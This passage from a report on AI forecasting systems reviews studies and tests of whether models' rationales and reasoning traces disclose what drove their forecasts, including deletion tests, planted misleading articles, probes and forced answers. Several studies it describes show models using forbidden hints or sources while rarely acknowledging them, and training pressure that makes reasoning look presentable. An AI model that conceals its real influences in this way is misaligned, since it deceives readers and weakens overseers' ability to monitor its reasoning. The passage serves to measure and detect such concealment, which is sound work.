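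Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small Llama model algebra problems with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than with unrelated solutions, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions barely changed. The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of 16 responses to each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

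Some of that improvement came from better algebra, because choosing among responses also helped when the solution was missing. A second test gives clearer evidence that the model relied more on forbidden information. The model had to choose "his" or "her" for someone with a stated profession, without relying on stereotypes. Choosing the highest-scoring responses increased the profession's effect on the share of stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

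Readers' preferences can keep a forecasting model's best source out of its published reasoning, even when the model has no instruction to ignore that source. Suppose a model writes four rationales for its 12% forecast on the mayor, and each independently has a 50% chance of admitting that the number came from the betting market. Readers find that admission disappointing and always prefer a rationale about the council and the investigation. If the operator publishes the readers' favourite, the admission appears only when all four rationales contain it, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The Brier score would not reveal the omission, because it is the same whichever rationale the operator publishes. Training the model on readers' choices would make it less likely to write the admission at all.

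Pressure on the rationale can also change the trace, because the same network usually produces both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several concerns about whether people will still be able to monitor reasoning. Showing traces to the public may add to this pressure. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers might then train the reasoning to "look safe", but don't recommend for or against showing it.

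OpenAI says it aims to avoid training its models to make their reasoning presentable. But Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, the models used as graders saw the reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning harder to monitor.

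Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders does not guarantee that it will be complete. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but acknowledged this less than 2% of the time. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

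An operator can train a forecasting model by rewarding accurate probabilities and leaving the reasoning trace ungraded. A separate model can then turn the trace into a readable rationale, which the operator can judge by whether it keeps the trace's main influences, not by whether readers like it. Training on that judgement would bring back some of the pressure that grading puts on the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) advises against training on its own scores for this reason.

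Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input showing whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden material, so that it could penalise responses that used the material without disclosing it. In their two tests, this made the language model less likely to produce misleading explanations.

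## Testing whether the reasoning and sources drove the forecast

If deleting a source changes a forecast but not the explanation, the explanation is probably incomplete. Sarfati and colleagues looked for such cases in a forecasting model. They also planted misleading articles, used probes to read the model's internal activations, and made a related model answer before reasoning. Their methods are worth copying, although their figures are less precise than they look.

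### Removing one article at a time

The removal test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. Each prompt contained a question and a few news articles. The model reasoned, answered in a few words and stated the probability that its answer was right. For example, one question asks which stadium will host a football match.

For each of 354 questions, the researchers took these steps:

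1. Run the original prompt three times and average the three probabilities.
2. Delete one article, renumber the others, run the new prompt three times and average again.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages as the change in the forecast.
4. Measure how much the reasoning changed.
5. Put the article back and repeat with the next one.

A model words its reasoning differently each time, even with the same prompt, so the fourth step has to allow for this. The researchers scored the similarity of two traces by averaging measures of shared words and shared character sequences. They compared the three original traces with each other, then with the traces written without the article, and subtracted the second similarity from the first. If the original traces have a similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.52 to the new traces, the change is 0.08, so deleting the article altered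 the text more than an ordinary rerun would. If the second similarity is 0.61, the change is −0.01, and the reasoning counts as unchanged.

Of the researchers' 1,303 deletions, 460 moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning counted as unchanged. Across all the deletions, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was 0.215, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both rank the deletions in the same order. A reader who compared the traces would therefore have had little idea which articles mattered most to the forecast.

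### How much of the 23% could be chance

Three runs are not many when the threshold is only five points. Suppose the probabilities from identical runs have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of 5.4. That difference would exceed five points about 35% of the time even if deleting the article had no effect. In the study, 460 of 1,303 deletions (also 35%) passed the threshold, so this small amount of variation would be enough to produce the observed rate. The 6.6 is an invented figure, chosen to match that rate, and the model's real variation may be smaller.

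Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured this kind of variation in a forecaster built on a different model of similar size. They ran the whole system twice on the same questions and took the median of five forecasts each time. The two medians still differed by 6 points on average. Some of that difference may have come from earlier stages, since the system also wrote its own search queries, whereas Sarfati and colleagues kept the articles fixed.

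Chance movements also inflate the share of influential articles that seem to leave the reasoning unchanged. If a deletion has no effect, the measured change in the reasoning will fall below zero about half the time. So if 214 of the 460 movements were due to chance, they could account for all 107 unchanged traces. The deletions for a question also share three original runs, so if those runs happen to give unusually high probabilities, every article for that question may appear to matter.

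A tester can measure the problem by running the original prompt three more times and treating those runs as a fake deletion. The share of fake deletions that pass the threshold shows how many of the real deletions probably passed by chance.

Text similarity is also a crude measure of reasoning. "The union can afford a long strike" and "the union cannot afford a long strike" share nearly all their words. Two traces may differ only in one sentence out of fifty about an article, which would barely affect the score. The researchers recorded separately whether each trace cited the deleted article, but they didn't use that information in calculating the 23%. It would be better to have a person or a judge model list the reasons in each trace and compare the lists.

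The forecast measure has a limitation too, because the probability refers to whatever answer the model gave. If deleting an article changes the answer from one stadium to another and the model is 50% confident in each, the study records no change in the forecast. The three runs that are averaged together may also give different answers. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the probability always refers to the same event.

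The question set may also make single articles unusually important. The model was right on 86–94% of questions whose articles contained the correct answer and on 26–33% of the others. Deleting the one article that names the right stadium shows whether the model looked up the answer, but not how it would weigh ten reports about a possible strike.

The finding that a model can use an article without showing it in its reasoning is still believable, because models in the earlier experiments also followed hints they did not mention. But 23% is a rough figure for one small model, so publishers shouldn't apply it to their own systems.

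### A worked example

An invented case shows how a publisher could run the test on one forecast. A system forecasts whether a city's bus drivers will strike before the end of March. Its rationale relies on an article about the union's strike ballot. The system also read a report that the bus company had hired replacement drivers, which the rationale doesn't mention. The publisher runs the forecast three times with every article and three times without each of these two:

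| Articles in the input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 38% | 41% | 44% | 41% |
| All except the ballot article (cited) | 37% | 41% | 42% | 40% |
| All except the replacement-driver report (not cited) | 25% | 28% | 31% | 28% |

Deleting the cited ballot article lowers the forecast by 1 point, and deleting the uncited replacement-driver report lowers it by 13. With so few runs, the margin of error on each difference is between 6 and 7 points. The replacement-driver report therefore almost certainly raised the forecast, by 6 to 20 points. The ballot article's effect is much less clear, because deleting it could lower the forecast by as much as 7 points or raise it by as much as 5. Twenty runs per row would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

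Even then, the ballot might matter more than the table suggests. If another article in the input also reports the ballot result, deleting only one of them leaves that information available to the model. The publisher should delete every article that reports the ballot and run the test again. If the forecast then drops to 25%, it did depend on the ballot, as the rationale stated, but didn't require the particular article cited.

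The publisher should also read the rationales from all nine runs. If the rationales written without the replacement-driver report make the same argument about the ballot as the others, that argument doesn't explain the 13-point gap between the two sets of forecasts. The publisher can correct the published rationale with one sentence: "A report that the company has hired replacement drivers raises this forecast from about 28% to 41%."

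If a publisher tests twenty articles that have no effect, one is likely to show a result outside its margin of error by chance. The publisher should therefore use new runs to retest any article that appears important before announcing that it drove the forecast.

### Planting a misleading article

Deleting an article shows whether the model used it. Researchers can also add a misleading article to test whether the model will follow false information and report having done so. For each of 489 questions, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article, which they added to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reasoning trace cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected the article's claims.

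The forecasting model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On another 14.7%, it discussed the article but did not follow it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%. This count is lenient, because a question counted as disclosed if any of its three traces cited the article. Of the individual traces that followed the article, 3.8% did not mention it.

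These percentages are much lower than the 23% from the deletions, but the planting test measured whether the trace mentioned the article at all, while the deletion test measured whether the text as a whole had changed. A planted article is also likely to stand out, because its author wrote it to point towards a particular wrong answer. A trace may well mention a startling report and still omit an ordinary one that moved the forecast by six points. Even when a trace cites an article, the citation doesn't show that the article was decisive.

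More worryingly, the model often treated the article as true. Lu and Zhang found the same weakness in three forecasters built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding five false articles that pointed towards "yes" raised the forecasts by 13–22 points more than adding five balanced articles on the same subject. The effect was almost the same whether the false articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. Larger models may be less affected by false articles, but neither study tested them.

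The balanced articles are an important control. They raised the forecasts by 3–7 points on their own, although they favoured neither side. Without them, Lu and Zhang would have attributed that rise to the false claims. Anyone who plants an article should also run the system with a neutral one of similar length, and should keep the planted article in a private copy of the input, where no other system can retrieve it.

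### Agents that choose what to read

In both of Sarfati and colleagues' tests, the articles were already in the prompt, whereas an agent chooses what to read as it goes. *Search Shapes Conclusions*, a 2026 paper on research agents, notes that early findings affect what an agent searches for next, which documents it chooses and when it decides to stop. If the bus strike agent never sees the replacement-driver report, it may never search for the company's contingency plans, and the forecast will lack that evidence too.

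A tester can measure a page's effect on the forecast in two ways. One is to save every page the agent read, delete one, and rerun only the final judgement on the rest, which measures the page's direct effect. The other is to block the page and let the agent do its research again. This includes the page's effect on later searches, but the results vary more between runs, and the agent may find the same facts elsewhere. Running both tests shows whether the page affected the forecast directly or by changing what the agent searched for next.

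Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, ran the second kind of test on an agent that answers factual questions by exploring a network of linked facts. The agent typically visited about twelve items and cited two. When the researchers removed the cited items and ran the agent again, 76% of its answers changed, and the number correct fell from 19 of 25 to nine. Removing the same number of random items changed 31% of the answers, so the citations did point to evidence that the agent needed.

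The researchers also removed the items the agent had visited but not cited. This changed 32% of the answers and left 17 correct. They conclude that uncited material influenced the agent too. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because removing about ten uncited items changed barely more answers than removing two random ones.

### What the probes detected

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the forecasting model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be correct. They checked whether the probe's estimate changed when they deleted or planted an article. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the forecast, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time.

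The researchers compare the probe's correlation of 0.565 with the 0.215 for written reasoning and call the probe a "lie detector". But the 0.215 covers only the deletions, while the 0.565 also includes the planted articles. Most planted articles changed the forecast, so combining them with deletions, which often had little effect, could raise the correlation. A fair comparison would use the same 1,303 deletions for both.

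There is also a simpler reason for the probe and the forecast to move together. The probability the model outputs is its estimate of whether its answer is correct, and the probe was trained to estimate the same thing. One would therefore expect the two to rise and fall together whether or not the model concealed anything.

In the 107 cases where the reasoning counted as unchanged, the probe moved by an average of 0.065, and it moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. This suggests many of the forecast shifts were accompanied by a change inside the model. But the probe cannot identify which article caused a shift or whether the reasoning omitted it. The researchers knew these cases were suspicious only because they had deleted the articles and compared the traces. The probe moved less in these cases than in others where the forecast had shifted by the same amount (0.065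 against 0.088), so a large movement is not a sign of concealment, and the probe is more accurately described as a confidence gauge than a lie detector.

A probe can be a useful gauge of confidence. When the forecasting model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.093 to 0.044, although it was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement was bigger on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two larger models that the researchers did not train. Some of this gain may be available without a probe. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's stated confidence, after an ordinary statistical correction, was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

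The researchers have a stake in these results. They work at Eternis, which made the forecasting model, and at Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internals and would benefit if probes are more informative than written reasoning. Goodfire's own research agent, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers say they reviewed everything it produced. None of this makes the results wrong, and those about written reasoning are not favorable to Eternis. But an independent group should repeat the work before a publisher relies on it.

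### Asking for the answer first

Sarfati and colleagues ran their forced-answer test on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so the model had to answer immediately. They did this ten times for each question and let the model reason normally another ten times.

On the main set of 302 questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. On two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, they matched 64% and 56% of the time. The model's confidence also changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its average confidence on each question with and without reasoning. Reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on the main set, because when the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer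 72% of the time.

The answers differed on 33% of questions, but some of those differences may be due to the model's ordinary variation between runs rather than to the reasoning. A matching answer shows that the model didn't need to write out its stated reasons to reach that answer, not that those reasons were false. These results and those of the deletion and planting tests come from different models, so nobody has yet shown that the same model both settles its forecasts early and leaves influential articles out of its reasoning.

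For a yes-or-no question, a publisher can compare the model's probabilities with and without reasoning. Suppose the bus strike system averages 39% when forced to answer immediately and 41% after reasoning. The reasoning moved the forecast by only two points, so the publisher should not present it as how the system reached 41%. The publisher can learn more by combining this test with evidence removal. If deleting the replacement-driver report also lowers the forced answer by 13 points, the report influences the forecast before the model has written anything, and reading the trace will not show how.

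The test can also show when a forecast settles. An agent's operator could force an answer after each page the agent reads, much as Boppana and colleagues did at points within a trace. If the forecast reaches 41% after the second page and stays there through the next ten, the later pages probably just confirmed it.

It isn't clear what results forced answers would give on the strongest current models. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on exam questions that mostly required recall, and found that they could predict the largest model's final answer much earlier in its reasoning than the smallest model's. A larger forecasting model might therefore settle more of its answers in advance. But forecasting may be more like the difficult science questions, where reasoning mattered more. The two studies share authors at Goodfire, so they are not independent.

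### Asking related questions

People who can't change a system's input can still ask it several questions whose probabilities must fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind. Four of them would apply to the bus strike like this:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a strike has a 41% chance, no strike has a 59% chance. |
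| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A strike lasting over a week cannot be more likely than a strike. |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | If a strike has a 41% chance and would close the schools half the time, the chance of both is about 20%. |
| P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | If a pay deal has a 60% chance, and a strike has a 15% chance with a deal and 80% without one, a strike has a 41% chance overall. |

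Since no forecaster is perfectly consistent, the checks need a measure of how serious a violation is. Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, also ten points off, but give a profit of about 0.06. The second profit is larger because a mistake of a few points matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

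OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the first of these rules on 58% of the pairs the researchers made from questions on forecasting platforms. When they reworded a question, its forecast changed by more than the threshold 56% of the time. Such a model's rationale can't fully explain its forecast, because the reasons to expect a strike should not depend on how someone words the question.

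More recent agents rarely fail such simple checks, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, so the company looks for forecasts that are logically possible but make no sense together. One example is an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together, these imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7-in-8 chance that it invades Austria. A model reviews each agent's forecasts for such problems and adjusts them. Of the nine agents, the one built on Claude Opus 5 needed the smallest adjustments, averaging 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the largest, averaging 2.04 points, and was the least accurate.

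Across the nine agents, consistency and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85. Paleka and colleagues had also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, although some of their checks did not show this. However, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several checks despite being useless. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

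Related questions can also test a specific reason. Suppose one reason given for the bus strike forecast is that the union has enough money for a long dispute. The system should then give a fairly high chance that a strike, once begun, will last more than a week. If it gives 5%, either the union's money had little to do with the forecast or the system has another, unstated reason. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a system that copied all its forecasts from a well-run betting market would also be consistent, whatever reasons it gave.

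The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer can make the next one fit. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses separate conversations to test whether the model has a stable view of the world, and a single conversation to test only whether it can keep its answers consistent with each other.

A publisher should also check that the recorded forecast matches the one reached in the reasoning. FutureSearch found that in eight of its revisions, the reviewing model recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning, nearly always just that number's first digit. Simple software can catch this error by comparing the two numbers.

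### Watching the forecast when news arrives

A rationale implies how the forecast should change when the facts do. A publisher can state this explicitly alongside the 41% forecast for the bus strike, saying that a pay deal would lower it to about 15% and a breakdown in talks would raise it to about 80%. If the talks then break down and the forecast rises only to 50%, readers can ask why. Other news may explain the difference, but the publisher should be able to point to it. Readers can apply this test without access to the model and without waiting for the end of March.

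In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) compared how models and human forecasters on Metaculus reacted to news. They matched 203 questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs, and asked each model for a forecast with and without the news. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The best model agreed with the human crowd only 35% of the time about whether a forecast should rise, fall or stay the same. Most of the models' updates were too small or went in inconsistent directions.

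When the researchers asked the models only for the direction, one model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%. So it was better at interpreting a piece of news than at changing its probability to match. A rationale from such a model could describe the news correctly even if the accompanying probability did not reflect it. Some of the difference may come from the study's design, because the models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which could not show a change of three or four points. The human forecasters had also seen more than the single news item that each model received.

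Another test looks for patterns across many updates. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not be able to predict whether the next update will be up or down. If there were good reason to expect the 41% to rise tomorrow, it should be higher today. The *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a measure, and its authors applied it to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The tester fits a line that predicts the change in each forecast from its starting value:

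change = *a* + *b* × starting probability.

For a rational forecaster, *b* should be zero. If *b* is positive, high forecasts tend to go higher and low ones lower, which suggests that the system's research mostly confirms its earlier forecasts. A negative *b* suggests that the system overreacts and then reverses. The researchers can calculate *b* without knowing any outcomes.

Random variation alone can produce a negative *b*. If a forecast that is usually 60% comes out at 68% on the first run, the next run will probably be lower even without new evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy estimates bias this test. Averaging several runs for each forecast reduces the bias, and rerunning the system without new evidence shows how large it is.

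### Who can run each test

What a person can test depends mainly on what they can change or read:

| Test | What the tester needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates after news | Dated forecasts and rationales | Anyone |
| Related questions | Permission to ask the system questions, or published forecasts on related events | Anyone, for systems open to the public |
| Evidence removal and planted articles | Saved inputs, prompts and the ability to rerun the system | The publisher, and outsiders if it releases these |
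| Forced answers | A way to switch off or cut short the reasoning | The developer, and publishers whose model allows it |
| Probes | The model's internal activations | The developer, and anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model |

For most publishers, evidence removal is the most useful of these, because it tests what readers care about, whether the sources drove the forecast, and works even if the model's owner hides the reasoning trace. It can be expensive. Removing each of ten sources in turn, with three runs each, plus three runs with all ten sources, takes 33 runs, or about $33 a question at FutureSearch's figure of about $1 a run. Twenty runs per condition would cost about $220. Reusing the saved pages is cheaper because the agent doesn't have to repeat its research.

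Rather than test every forecast, a publisher could pick 50 at random each quarter, find the source with the largest effect on each one, and publish how often the rationale mentioned that source. It should choose the forecasts before anyone looks at the rationales, since a publisher that picks its own examples will tend to pick good ones. It should also publish the results of the fake deletions, so readers can see how much of the movement in the forecasts was due to chance.

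Outsiders who have only the forecasts and rationales can still record what would change each forecast, according to its rationale, and check whether the forecast changes when that happens. Developers can test the most, because they can run forced answers, probes and deletions on the same questions. Running all of these tests on one large model, repeated enough times to measure the noise, would settle several of the doubts about Sarfati and colleagues' results.

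## How readers respond to a visible rationale

Seeing the rationale for a forecast may lead readers to trust the system more, follow it more often, make better decisions or feel more certain. Studies often treat these as one effect, but one can improve while another gets worse.

### Four different outcomes

Trust is how reliable a reader believes the system is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how often the reader follows the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Accuracy is how often the reader's final decision is right. Calibration is how closely the reader's confidence matches how often the advice, or the decision, is right.

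Suppose a system predicts whether each of 100 bills will pass, and 60 of its predictions are right. One group of readers sees only the predictions, and another also sees a rationale for each. These invented figures show what might happen:

| Outcome | Prediction only | Prediction and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: how sure readers are that a prediction is right | 62% | 80% |
| Reliance: predictions followed | 70 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
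| Right predictions followed | 48 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Accuracy: right decisions | 66 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Calibration: gap between confidence and the system's accuracy | 2 points | 20 points |

Trust and reliance are higher in the second group. Accuracy is the same, because these readers follow eight more right predictions and eight more wrong ones. Calibration is much worse, since they are 80% sure of advice that is right 60% of the time. Putting 80% on every prediction gives an average Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A publisher who asked readers only about trust would conclude that the rationales had worked.

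### Adding an explanation to a prediction

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of a prediction with and without an explanation, though not for future events. In the study, 320 participants read short profiles and judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

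People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. A persuasive explanation seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker. An extremely persuasive one, which used exaggerated language, increased reliance less. None of the explanations measurably changed people's accuracy or calibration.

Relying more on a system that is right 70% of the time should normally help. If people followed both its right and its wrong predictions ten percentage points more often, they would make seven more right decisions in every hundred and three more wrong ones. But reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. People who saw only the prediction were better at recognising when to ignore it. This part of the analysis was exploratory. With 80 people per style, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy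 is about three points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss.

People have trouble judging from an explanation whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants' estimates were higher for the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

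In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 points on average. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others. On the exam questions, readers chose their own answer after seeing the model's. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

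Steyvers and colleagues used factual questions and deliberately withheld the model's probability. Unlike the participants, readers of a published forecast can see from the probability how uncertain the system is. The results therefore don't show whether a persuasive rationale would lead someone to treat a 70% forecast as if it were 90%.

An explanation is more useful to someone who can check it or combine it with other knowledge. Readers of the Bright Line Watch page could look up Nancy Lacore's candidacy, and the people who learned from others' explanations in the ten-month tournament were forecasters themselves. But most participants in the exam experiments lacked the expertise to correct the model.

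### Experiments with forecasts

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people made forecasts and could each consult a chatbot. In November 2023, they estimated six quantities for the end of December, including the number of commercial flights in operation and the value of the rouble. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, which included starting from past frequencies, giving the evidence for and against an estimate, and explaining how it had weighed that evidence. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

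Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance, and it depended on a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, which some people may have answered with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 29% smaller with the overconfident one. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so this result is more tentative.

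An overconfident assistant may have helped because many people had little idea how large these quantities were. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of flights by 46%, which is poor but much better than a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten. People with this assistant made far smaller errors on the flights question than the control group did.

The overconfident assistant may have made the group's combined forecast worse. Without the Bitcoin question, the average error of the median forecast was 0.28 with the overconfident assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so correcting them improves it little, but the median becomes less accurate if everyone moves towards the same mistaken number. But with the Bitcoin question included, the group using the overconfident assistant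 had the most accurate median forecast, so this result is also uncertain.

The experiment doesn't show how much the assistants' reasons contributed to the result. The control group had a weaker model and received neither numbers nor forecasting arguments, so any of these differences could explain the result. The researchers also compared accuracy rather than trust or confidence. An experiment to test the effect of reasons would have to give everyone the same forecast and show the reasons to only some participants.

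Research on statistical forecasts offers an older comparison. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and others, in which explaining a computer's forecast made people more willing to accept it and more confident. It made no difference whether the explanation covered the statistical method or what the forecast meant for the data. (A DSS is a decision support system, software that advises people who make decisions.)

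In an experiment, Gönül and colleagues gave 116 business students 30 charts of stock prices. Each chart came with a forecast for the next week, a range that should contain the price 95% of the time, and an explanation that was either long or short and either confident or tentative. The students could change the forecast or the range.

In one study, researchers generated prices artificially and forecast them with a formula that used only past prices. One explanation of a forecast attributed a rise in price to a new government subsidy, called the rise excessive and predicted a fall. There was no subsidy, so it could not have influenced the forecast. The 47 students who rated the explanations still found them slightly helpful on average. They did not know how the researchers had made the forecasts, so they could not tell that these plausible explanations misrepresented the method.

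Students changed 27% of the forecasts whose explanations they rated helpful and 55% of those whose explanations they rated misleading. Their final forecasts were also more accurate when they found the explanation helpful. This doesn't prove that good explanations improved their judgement. A student who disagreed with a forecast for other reasons may have called its explanation misleading and then made the forecast less accurate by changing it.

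### Whether persuasive answers come true

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more convincing answers are more likely to come true, using 500 questions about the future of AI research. For example, a system might have to choose which of several research directions would gain momentum, using only papers published before a cutoff date. The researchers compared its choice with later developments, and separately estimated how persuasive a reviewer would find the answer.

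Three annotators scored each of 1,200 answers, a subset of the total, without seeing what happened later. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these scores. For pairs of answers to the same question, the model's predictions matched the annotators' judgment of which was more persuasive 82% of the time.

Averaged over five ways of running each model, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 for persuasiveness and GLM-4.6 scored 0.55. Yet their choices matched later developments almost equally well, scoring 0.63 and 0.62. Giving a model research tools made its answers more persuasive on average but improved its choices only modestly.

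Tian and colleagues also checked the individual claims in each answer against later evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 on this measure and GLM-4.6 scored 0.53. With only four models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a convincing answer may get more of the details right without reaching a better conclusion.

In one answer, the system ranked the evaluation of robots and other embodied AI last among research priorities because the tools were immature. The reference answer, based on later developments, ranked it first for the same reason. A reader who checked the citations would have found good evidence that the tools were immature, but would not have learned that the ranking was wrong.

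*ForeSci* uses questions that call for choices and rankings rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show whether forecasts with persuasive rationales have better Brier scores. A publisher could test this by having people rate how persuasive its rationales are before the questions resolve, then comparing the ratings with the scores.

### Choosing how to present a rationale

The experiments support some choices better than others:

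| Choice | Evidence from other tasks | Evidence from forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rationale short | Longer text raised confidence but did not improve judgement | No clear effect of length alone |
| Match the wording to the system's confidence | Improved calibration in a simulation | Untested in these experiments |
| Show reasons against the forecast | Mixed: two-sided explanations lowered confidence in right and wrong judgements | Not tested separately |
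| Show the track record beside the rationale | Untested in these experiments | Untested in these experiments |

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations of different lengths. The long ones typically had 64–115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24–34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident with short explanations than with none, and most confident with long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people were using length as a sign of quality.

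Gönül and colleagues found that neither the length of an explanation nor its confident wording alone affected how often students changed a forecast. Students changed the width of the range least when the explanation was both long and confident, by 14% on average, compared with 17% when it was long and tentative. This difference is doubtful because the researchers analyzed each student's 30 answers as if they came from 30 different people.

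A publisher should therefore cut sentences that add neither evidence nor a reason, but keep the conditions that readers need. Removing the Nigerian union president's remark about meeting again shortened that rationale but made it more misleading. The full version can go behind a button. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between showing reasoning immediately, after a delay or on request. Each version had only 22 or 23 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Some participants asked for a summary first and the full reasoning on request.

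A single sentence about how certain a model is can change how often people accept its answers. Sun and colleagues showed 68 people answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with reasoning that was either correct or contained an error. The reasoning ended with a statement that the model was certain, a statement that it was uncertain, or neither. People accepted 96% of answers with the certain statement, 91% with no statement and 84% with the uncertain one. Trust and confidence followed the same order.

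The researchers attached the certain statement equally often to correct and faulty reasoning, so it gave readers no information about which they were seeing. Yet replacing the uncertain statement with the certain one raised acceptance by 12 points, while replacing faulty reasoning with correct reasoning raised it by only 8. Lower acceptance was not always an improvement. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning first placed the city in California, so rejecting it for that error would have been wrong.

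Uncertain wording is useful when it reflects real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues showed each question with different wordings to different people, then kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. Among these, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because recognising a doubtful answer did not tell them the right one. The researchers simulated this policy from existing responses and did not test it on readers who saw matched wording throughout.

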